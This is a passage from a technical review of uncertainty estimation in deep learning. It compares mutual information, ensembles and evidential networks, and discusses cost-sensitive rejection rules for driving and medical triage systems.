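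Such a gain requires nearly all the large moves to involve errors. If the differences between two scores are unrelated to whether predictions are right, the scores will have similar AUROCs. The correlations in the benchmark therefore make a large advantage for mutual information less likely, but they can't rule out a large advantage or a large disadvantage. The Gaussian process results show that correlated scores can perform quite differently.

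### How much correlation the data force

Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is unavoidable because both can occur in the same images. Networks train on fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones in ImageNet, so their epistemic uncertainty should be higher on the ambiguous ones. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced expected entropy, the aleatoric estimate, with disagreement between human annotators. The rank correlation between this disagreement and the networks' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, far below the correlations between the epistemic estimates and expected entropy.

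The true ceiling is probably higher than 0.45, because a limited number of annotators gives a noisy measure of ambiguity, and noise weakens correlations. The researchers also had to use the networks' disagreement as a proxy for missing knowledge, which can't be observed directly. They found a correlation of only 0.15 between the single network's softmax uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance. But the distance predicted errors poorly, so a score can be distinct from softmax uncertainty without helping to detect mistakes.

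De Jong and colleagues object to using the correlation between estimates of ambiguity and missing knowledge to test whether the estimates separate the two. Accurate estimates must correlate if ambiguity and missing knowledge really occur together, but two estimates that both measure total uncertainty would correlate as well, so the test can't tell these cases apart. The researchers instead propose changing one source of uncertainty at a time and observing how both estimates respond.

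### Withholding training data

In their main experiment, de Jong and colleagues trained small networks on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10. As in Kendall and Gal's test on road scenes, the epistemic score should fall as the training set grows, and the aleatoric score should stay the same. Mutual information, the epistemic score, did fall for all four methods they tested. Expected entropy, the aleatoric score, rose, although the images were no more ambiguous. In a second experiment, they gave some training images wrong labels, which should raise the aleatoric score and leave the epistemic score the same.

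A 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, extends the test to ImageNet with an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch. The table shows how strongly each score's average correlated with the error rate, with unwanted correlations given as absolute values. An ideal epistemic score would have 1 in the first column and 0 in the second.

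| Score | When training data shrink | When label noise grows |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.974 | 0.015 |
| Variance between members | 0.975 | 0.635 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.973 | 0.687 |
| Expected entropy | 0.947 | 0.999 |

Mutual information closely tracked the loss of training data and hardly changed with wrong labels, which is good evidence that it can measure missing knowledge. The pairwise measure of Schweighofer and colleagues, designed to improve on it, changed with both. Expected entropy also changed with both, so it did not isolate aleatoric uncertainty.

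Each correlation on ImageNet rests on only four training conditions and one run, and each point is an average over the whole test set. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a score can behave correctly on average without doing so for individual inputs, which are what matter for error detection. If mutual information doubled for every image when the training set shrank, it would pass this correlation test but still rank the images in the same order.

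Mucsányi and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on CIFAR-10. The table shows average scores on the test images for networks trained on 10% and 100% of the data.

| Method | Mutual information, 10% | Mutual information, 100% | Expected entropy, 10% | Expected entropy, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.161 | 0.037 | 0.235 | 0.084 |
| Dropout | 0.103 | 0.037 | 0.209 | 0.055 |
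| Laplace | 0.181 | 0.070 | 0.272 | 0.107 |
| Evidential | 0.296 | 0.083 | 1.701 | 0.716 |
| Shallow ensemble | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.228 | 0.076 |

Here expected entropy fell as the data grew, the reverse of what de Jong and colleagues found. The length of training may explain this. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when there were fewer images, because they had found that underfitting raised expected entropy. Long training on few images can make each network's predictions confident, so that a lack of knowledge appears as disagreement between networks, while short training leaves each network's predictions uncertain and the same lack of knowledge appears as expected entropy. Changing the training schedule could therefore shift uncertainty between disagreement and expected entropy without changing how much knowledge is missing.

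The shallow ensemble's output layers share one set of features and are trained on the loss of their average prediction. They barely disagreed even when trained on a tenth of the data. Such near-zero disagreement might still rank images correctly, but it does not indicate that the networks lack knowledge.

De Jong and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one class withheld at a time, then tried to detect images of that class. With ensembles of ten networks, mutual information had an AUROC of 70.1% and expected entropy 68.9%. With dropout, the figures were 64.9% and 65.1%. The researchers suggest that the networks map images of the missing class onto the same internal features as images of familiar classes. They left this test out of their summary measure because the two scores behaved similarly. One could equally count this result as a failure of mutual information, since a missing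 class is a clear case of missing knowledge.

No method was consistently best. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best and that Flipout, which adds random noise to the weights, could give no epistemic uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues also recommend ensembles, but Flipout scored better than ensembles on their summary measure, where 0 is perfect, averaging 0.363 against 0.434 over four datasets.

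### Tests on genomic data

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) generated artificial DNA to control the source of uncertainty. Each 150-letter sequence contained a short pattern that one of six proteins binds to, and the network had to identify the protein. One altered dataset lacked the patterns. In another, the researchers swapped the labels of two proteins in half of each protein's examples, about a sixth of the training data. They also used real data on protein binding and bone-marrow cell types.

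The study compared ensembles of ten networks, dropout, and Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for every weight. The Bayesian networks responded most consistently to unfamiliar data and unequal class sizes, and their uncertainty also identified the classes with swapped labels. Ensembles responded less specifically, although they had done well on images. Dropout matched the Bayesian networks on the sequences but was uncertain about every cell. The cell classifier had only ten units per layer and a dropout rate of 30%, so the random passes may have disagreed mainly because each one removed a large share of a small network.

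The cell classifiers also worked from a summary of each cell, 20 numbers that another network had computed in advance. If that summary left out a difference between two cell types, the classifiers would all learn that the types look alike. The classifiers' uncertainty would seem aleatoric, although a better summary could remove it.

Saran and colleagues describe the standard deviation or variance of the members' predictions as the usual uncertainty score for an ensemble. Such scores tend to resemble mutual information. *Not Just How Much, But Where* explains that Smith and Gal (2018) expanded the logarithm in mutual information as a series and found that the leading term is proportional to the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over the classes. Replacing mutual information with a standard deviation is therefore unlikely to turn a weak ranking of errors into a strong one.

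The resemblance is weaker when predictions are confident. For small differences between members, a closer approximation is

mutual information ≈ ½ Σₖ [variance of pₘ(k)] / q(k)

Dividing by q(k) gives more weight to differences in small probabilities, so mutual information, unlike variance, depends on the size of the members' probabilities as well as their spread. This may also explain why variance responded to label noise on ImageNet and mutual information did not. Noisy labels make predictions less extreme, and the same variance then corresponds to less mutual information.

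### Criticism of evidential networks

The main criticism of evidential networks is that their evidence does not represent what the network has learned from data. De Jong and colleagues excluded them for this reason, citing *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* Mucsányi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results support the criticism. The evidential network's aleatoric and epistemic estimates correlated at 0.9993, so they were practically the same score. After training on all the data, its expected entropy was 0.716, against 0.084 for the deep ensemble, even though the images were the same and most have obvious labels.

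The design itself affects the uncertainty estimate. Each class starts with a count of 1, so with ten classes, evidence of 20 for one class and none for the others gives that class a probability of only 70%. Training also includes a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Engineers choose its strength, so the amount of uncertainty depends partly on a setting, as it does with dropout. The original setting prevented the network from learning ImageNet, and Mucsányi and colleagues had to make the penalty a thousand times weaker.

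A score could find errors without measuring missing knowledge. Evidential methods had the best AUROC for error detection on ImageNet, including on distorted images and on mixtures of distorted and ordinary ones, but they also made more errors, which can itself raise AUROC. Their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy, and they no longer led in selective prediction, where the metric takes accuracy into account. The researchers also used whichever score worked best for each method, so the result doesn't show that the epistemic estimates were responsible.

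### Pretrained and larger networks

Engineers now often adapt a pretrained network to a new task, which can reduce disagreement among ensemble members. De Jong and colleagues adapted three copies of one ImageNet network to CIFAR-10, and the copies disagreed much less than networks trained from scratch. Their mutual information also separated missing data from label noise poorly. Mutual information should not correlate with label noise, and expected entropy should not correlate with missing data, but both correlations were at least 0.90.

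All the networks in the ImageNet benchmark started from the same pretrained weights, which may weaken the benchmark as evidence against disagreement in general. An ensemble with separate starting points might have detected more. But pretraining can't fully explain the high correlations between scores, because Mucsányi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and most of the correlations there were even higher.

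Increasing network size could similarly reduce disagreement, even on unfamiliar inputs. If a large network behaves somewhat like an average of many smaller ones, two large networks will differ less than two small ones, because averages vary less than their parts. Neither benchmark tests this, because neither varied size while keeping the data and training fixed. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models agree more on their errors, which is consistent with this explanation, but accuracy is not the same as size.

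Larger networks may disagree less because they have learned more, in which case their epistemic uncertainty should fall. Even if disagreement shrinks too much, the ranking of errors stays the same as long as it shrinks by the same proportion for every input. Errors would become harder to detect if disagreement shrank most on inputs that the larger networks still get wrong. To test for this, researchers could train ensembles of networks of several sizes from scratch on the same data and measure how many of each ensemble's errors fall among the predictions with the least disagreement.

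## Ranking errors by the harm they cause

Most of the comparisons so far weight all errors equally, so a missed pedestrian counts no more than a needless stop. A safety engineer would rather rank predictions by the harm they are likely to cause, which depends on both the probability of an error and its severity.

### Chow's rule and unequal costs

Chow (1957) theorized that a machine that reads printed characters should minimize its expected risk, using weights that its designers set in advance for the consequences of each decision. As an alternative, Chow proposed minimizing the error rate for a given rate of rejected characters.

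The simplest version of Chow's rule treats all errors as equally bad. If an error has a loss of 1 and a fallback, such as handing over to the driver, has a loss of c, the system should fall back whenever the top-class probability is at most 1 − c. A fallback loss of 0.1 gives a threshold of 90%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a c that can differ between inputs. For example, sudden braking carries little risk on an empty road and much more with a lorry close behind.

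If errors differ in cost, the system should compare the fallback with the expected cost of the prediction. Let cost(j, k) be the cost of outputting class j when the true class is k:

expected cost of output j = Σₖ q(k) × cost(j, k)

The system flags a prediction when this value exceeds the loss from using the fallback. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the same ordering is also best for accepting as many predictions as possible while keeping their average loss below a limit, and for accepting a fixed share of predictions with the lowest average loss. Neither aim requires assigning a loss to the fallback, which helps if engineers can't express a collision and a delay in the same units. Hofman and colleagues' proof about rejection curves uses only the expected loss of each prediction, so it should also hold when some errors are worse than others, although they leave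 cost-sensitive settings to future work.

Suppose that missing a person costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and correct outputs cost nothing.

| Output | Top-class probability | Possible error | Cost of that error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clear" | 0.95 | Missed person | 100 | 5 |
| "person" | 0.60 | False alarm | 1 | 0.4 |

The max-softmax score ranks the second output as more doubtful, although the first has 12.5 times the expected harm. With a 90% threshold, the system would flag the harmless output and accept the dangerous one.

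With two classes, this conflict arises only between predictions of different classes. Among "clear" outputs, a lower top-class probability always means a higher expected cost, so engineers could keep the softmax score and set a separate threshold for each output. With a third class, separate thresholds are not enough. Suppose the classifier gives "clear" 90%, "person" 1% and "plastic bag" 9%, and missing a bag costs 1. The expected cost is 1.09, well below the 5 in the table, even though the top-class probability is lower.

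Mutual information does not reflect these costs either. It is zero for both image A and image C from the earlier example, while the expected costs of "clear" are 45 and 1.

### Changing the decision instead of flagging it

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends choosing the output with the lowest expected cost, even if another class is more probable. A bank, for example, can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. With the costs above, the car should output "person" whenever the probability of a person is at least

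cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1/101

or about 1%. For the image with a 95% probability of "clear", switching to "person" would reduce the expected cost from 5 to 0.95. Flagging that image and asking for help may be unnecessary if the car can simply brake.

A fallback is worthwhile only if its expected loss is lower than that of either output. Suppose slowing down gently has a loss of 0.5. The car should then treat the road as clear if the probability of a person is below 0.5%, slow down if it is between 0.5% and 50%, and brake if it is above 50%. A fallback with a loss of 1 or more would never be the best choice, because at least one of the two outputs always has an expected loss of about 0.99 or less.

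Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. A correct "person" output also makes the car stop, so if the false alarm's cost of 1 represents lost time, a correct stop should cost 1 as well. Here, the correction only moves the threshold from 1/101 to 1/100. Costs can also vary between cases. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of that payment. Similarly, the cost of missing a person would rise with the car's speed.

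### The need for accurate probabilities

Decisions based on expected cost can depend on very small probabilities. Image C has a 1% probability of containing a person, which is almost exactly the braking threshold. The car would treat the road as clear at 0.9% and brake at 1.1%. An engineer would need about 38,000 similar images to measure an error rate near 1% to within 0.1 percentage points.

With two classes, uniform overconfidence does not change a ranking by top-class probability, but it can reverse a ranking by expected cost. Suppose missing a person has a cost of 100 and a false alarm has a cost of 1. If the true probability of a person is 2% in an image that the network labels "clear" and 60% in an image that it labels "person", the expected costs are 2 and 0.4. If the network's logits are twice as far apart as they should be, it estimates those probabilities as 0.04% and 69%. The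 estimated costs are then 0.04 and 0.31, so the "clear" prediction appears safer even though it is more dangerous.

The predicted probabilities also depend on how common each class is in the training data. Elkan derives a correction that multiplies the predicted odds of a class by the ratio of its odds on the road to its odds in training. If half the training images show a person but only 1% of the images on the road do, a predicted probability of 5% should become about 0.05%. The expected harm of outputting "clear" then falls from 5 to 0.05. The correction assumes that people and empty roads look the same in both sets of images.

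*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class as a remedy and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Elkan similarly advises finding the best threshold for naive Bayes classifiers by testing instead of calculating it from the costs, because their probabilities are often too extreme, though their rankings tend to be right.

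### Disagreement as a reason for caution

Suppose that outputting "clear" when a person is present has a harm score of 100, and that two ensemble members give "person" probabilities of 1% and 9%. The expected harm of outputting "clear" is 1 if the first member is right and 9 if the second is right, for an average of 5. On another image, both members give 5%, so the expected harm is also 5. The spread between members makes no difference because averaging their expected harms always gives the same result as calculating the expected harm from their averaged probabilities. A cautious rule could instead use the highest expected harm from any member, which is 9 for the first image and 5 for the second.

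Mutual information is also higher for the first image, at 0.019 nats against zero, but it does not depend on which error is more harmful. If the members gave "person" 91% and 99%, mutual information would still be 0.019 nats. The output would then be "person", and the worst member's expected cost would be only 0.09, a hundredth of the value for the first image. A cautious rule should therefore measure the spread in the members' expected costs.

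Two arguments for caution are that an ensemble's average comes from a few imperfect networks and that the same mistake can affect a whole fleet of cars. Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 images like the first image and outputs "clear" every time. It misses about 100 people if the first ensemble member is right and about 900 if the second member is right. With 10,000 images like the second image, it misses about 500. Both groups have the same expected total, but a regulator that tolerated at most 600 misses would have reason to treat the first group as riskier.

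The worst-member rule also becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. If each network independently has a 10% chance of giving the higher probability, at least one does so on 41% of images with five networks and on 99% with fifty. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average predicted harm would avoid this flaw. However, any measure of spread can miss errors that all the members share. A rule based only on missed people would also leave out the danger of braking in front of another car.

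Engineers can also make a system more cautious by lowering the threshold on average cost, without measuring disagreement. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) uses costs that rise when a robot moves fast, is near obstacles or has degraded sensors. This reduced the total cost of missed failures from 313 with fixed costs to 82, but mainly because the system used a stricter threshold. At equal false-alarm rates, its score for detecting severe events was 0.986, against 0.984 with fixed costs. Tests of disagreement-based caution should therefore also compare methods at equal false-alarm rates.

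Unfamiliarity can enter the calculation more directly if the system may receive inputs from outside the training distribution. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best score is then

doubt = expected loss on familiar inputs + w × g(x)

where g(x) is the probability density of the input under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its density under the familiar one. The weight w depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how costly it is to accept them. Mutual information could serve as a rough substitute for g(x), but only for unfamiliar inputs on which the ensemble members disagree.

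### Driving studies and the cost of errors

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020) point out that classifying a pedestrian as a static object with high confidence can be disastrous, while the same error with low confidence can trigger a fallback. They compared uncertainty methods by remaining error rate, the share of all predictions that are wrong but accepted, and remaining accuracy rate, the share that are right and accepted. The remaining error rate is the same quantity as the generalized risk that Traub and colleagues later used.

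The researchers tested ordinary softmax, dropout, an ensemble of seven networks, a network that learns its own confidence, and evidential networks. On CIFAR-10, flagging uncertain predictions could reduce the number of accepted errors from almost 12 to 2 per 100 images, but the system would then accept 75 correct predictions and flag the other 23 images. The ensemble gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. On German traffic signs, softmax performed similarly to dropout and learned confidence, though it could not reduce accepted errors as far.

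These results favour ensembles, but Henne and colleagues did not include mutual information among the scores they tested. Although they were concerned about severity, their remaining error rate counts every error equally, so mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign raises it as much as confusing two similar speed limits.

Newer driving metrics take harm into account. *EPSM* (2025) combines the likely severity of injuries with the criticality of the situation. Its severity scale runs from 0 to 1, with values of 0.8 or more when a fatal collision is more likely than not. The metric also gives extra weight to the worst case, so that many good detections cannot hide one dangerous miss.

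*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of an error. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, between 70% and 84% of missed objects fell in the safe zone of its braking measure, so counting every miss equally would greatly exaggerate the danger. About 90% of the missed cars that the measure rated critical were outside the vehicle's path, so many of the remaining misses were also false alarms. The calculation does not use lane information, so it can treat an oncoming car in the next lane as a threat.

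*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) instead assigns weights to difficult conditions to choose which images to examine. Occlusion by vehicles has a weight of 0.23, night 0.19, small or distant pedestrians 0.15, and glare 0.11. A night image with an occluding vehicle gets 0.42. These weights come from a safety argument, not from measured harm. Glare and motion blur have lower weights partly because they were rare in the 1,000 available images. That may be reasonable for planning tests, but the rarity of glare does not make missing a person in it any less serious.

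These metrics rate perception errors or scenes. To evaluate an uncertainty score, researchers would need to add up the harm from the errors it fails to flag.

### Medical studies with unequal costs

*Not Just How Much, But Where* tests doubt scores on a problem with unequal costs, grading eye disease in people with diabetes. Missing a severe case can lead to permanent loss of sight, while a false alarm leads to another examination. Mutual information doesn't distinguish confusion between two mild grades from confusion between a mild and a severe one. The paper therefore takes the approximation of mutual information from the previous section and scores each class's contribution to it separately:

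C(k) = [variance of pₘ(k)] / [2q(k)]

Because of the division by q(k), disagreement about severe disease can still raise the score when the networks consider it unlikely.

The researchers sorted a combined dataset of 39,970 eye photographs into four grades, two of them critical. They ran 30 random passes through a Bayesian network and measured how many of the critical cases it accepted were misclassified as safe. Ranking cases by how much the critical grades contributed to the disagreement between passes reduced this risk, averaged over coverage levels, by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance-based scores, which suggests that it is useful to know which class the disagreement concerns.

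The study's ten scores also included one minus the averaged top-class probability, but the main results compare the new score only with mutual information and variance. They don't show whether disagreement about critical grades predicts hazardous errors better than the averaged probability of those grades, which an expected-cost score would use.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) compares mutual information and softmax confidence more directly. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues trained five networks to classify lumps in the thyroid gland as benign or malignant. If mutual information was above a threshold, a radiologist reviewed the image. Otherwise, the system recommended a needle biopsy when the probability of cancer was high, suggested no biopsy when it was low, and sent intermediate cases for review.

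The system recommended a biopsy for 60% of 5,000 images, suggested no biopsy for 8.9%, and sent the rest to a radiologist. It suggested no biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant images. Variance and a score based on the top-class probability both ranked errors better than mutual information did, as measured by AURC and AUGRC. These metrics count missed cancers and needless biopsies equally. The triage outcomes separate the two kinds of error, and no score was consistently best across them.

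None of these studies compares mutual information with averaged top-class probability by the total harm of the errors that each lets through. The evidence against mutual information in ordinary error detection therefore can't settle which measure is better at detecting harmful errors. Mutual information might do better if the most dangerous classes were also the rarest in the training data, as humans were for Kendall and Gal's depth model. But a score based on expected harm would also give these classes more weight, so a fair test would include it.

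### What a hazard analyst can record

A hazard analyst identifies how a system could cause harm and records the evidence that its safeguards work. Aravantinos and Schlicht, who worked for car companies, observe that researchers often justify uncertainty estimation by its use in safety-critical systems but seldom explain precisely how it supports safety engineering. The scores support different entries in the analyst's records:

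| Result | What the analyst can record |
|---|---|
| Averaged top-class probability of 95% | About 5% of such predictions are wrong, if tests on similar data confirm it |
| Expected cost of 5 | The estimated harm, if tests support the probabilities and the costs are justified |
| High mutual information | The networks disagree, and the training data may lack similar images |
| Low mutual information | The networks give similar probabilities |

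A hazardous error can occur even when mutual information is low, because the networks can all make the same uncertain prediction, as on image A, or the same confident but wrong one, as on image C if it shows a person.

Corrupted data can even make networks appear more certain. Ulmer and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from 588 features. To simulate faulty data, they multiplied one feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the whole test set. For most methods, the AUROC for detecting the corrupted records fell as the corruption grew, to well below 50%, which means the models were usually more certain about corrupted records than about real ones. One likely reason is that an extreme value pushes all the networks towards an extreme prediction, so the members of an ensemble would agree. Two of the methods that estimate uncertainty from several sets of weights did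 not follow this trend.

An analyst can instead record how often hazardous errors occur among predictions with low mutual information. In the thyroid study, the networks agreed on 443 images and gave them a probability of cancer low enough to suggest no biopsy. Fourteen of these images (3.2%) were malignant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 5% if the images are independent. Sadib and colleagues could not verify their independence because the files do not identify patients.

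That 3.2% applies only to similar patients and images. About 71% of the images in the dataset were malignant. If 5% were malignant and the system performed equally well on each class, fewer than 0.1% of its no-biopsy suggestions would be wrong. But the system may perform differently on other data. When Sadib and colleagues applied it unchanged to another dataset, its AUROC for distinguishing malignant from benign images fell from 94% to 79%, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies rose from 1.4 to 19 percentage points. The system sent 83.7% of those images to a radiologist, which limited automatic errors but left it with little practical use. A hospital would have to measure the error rate on its own patients before relying on the no-biopsy suggestions.
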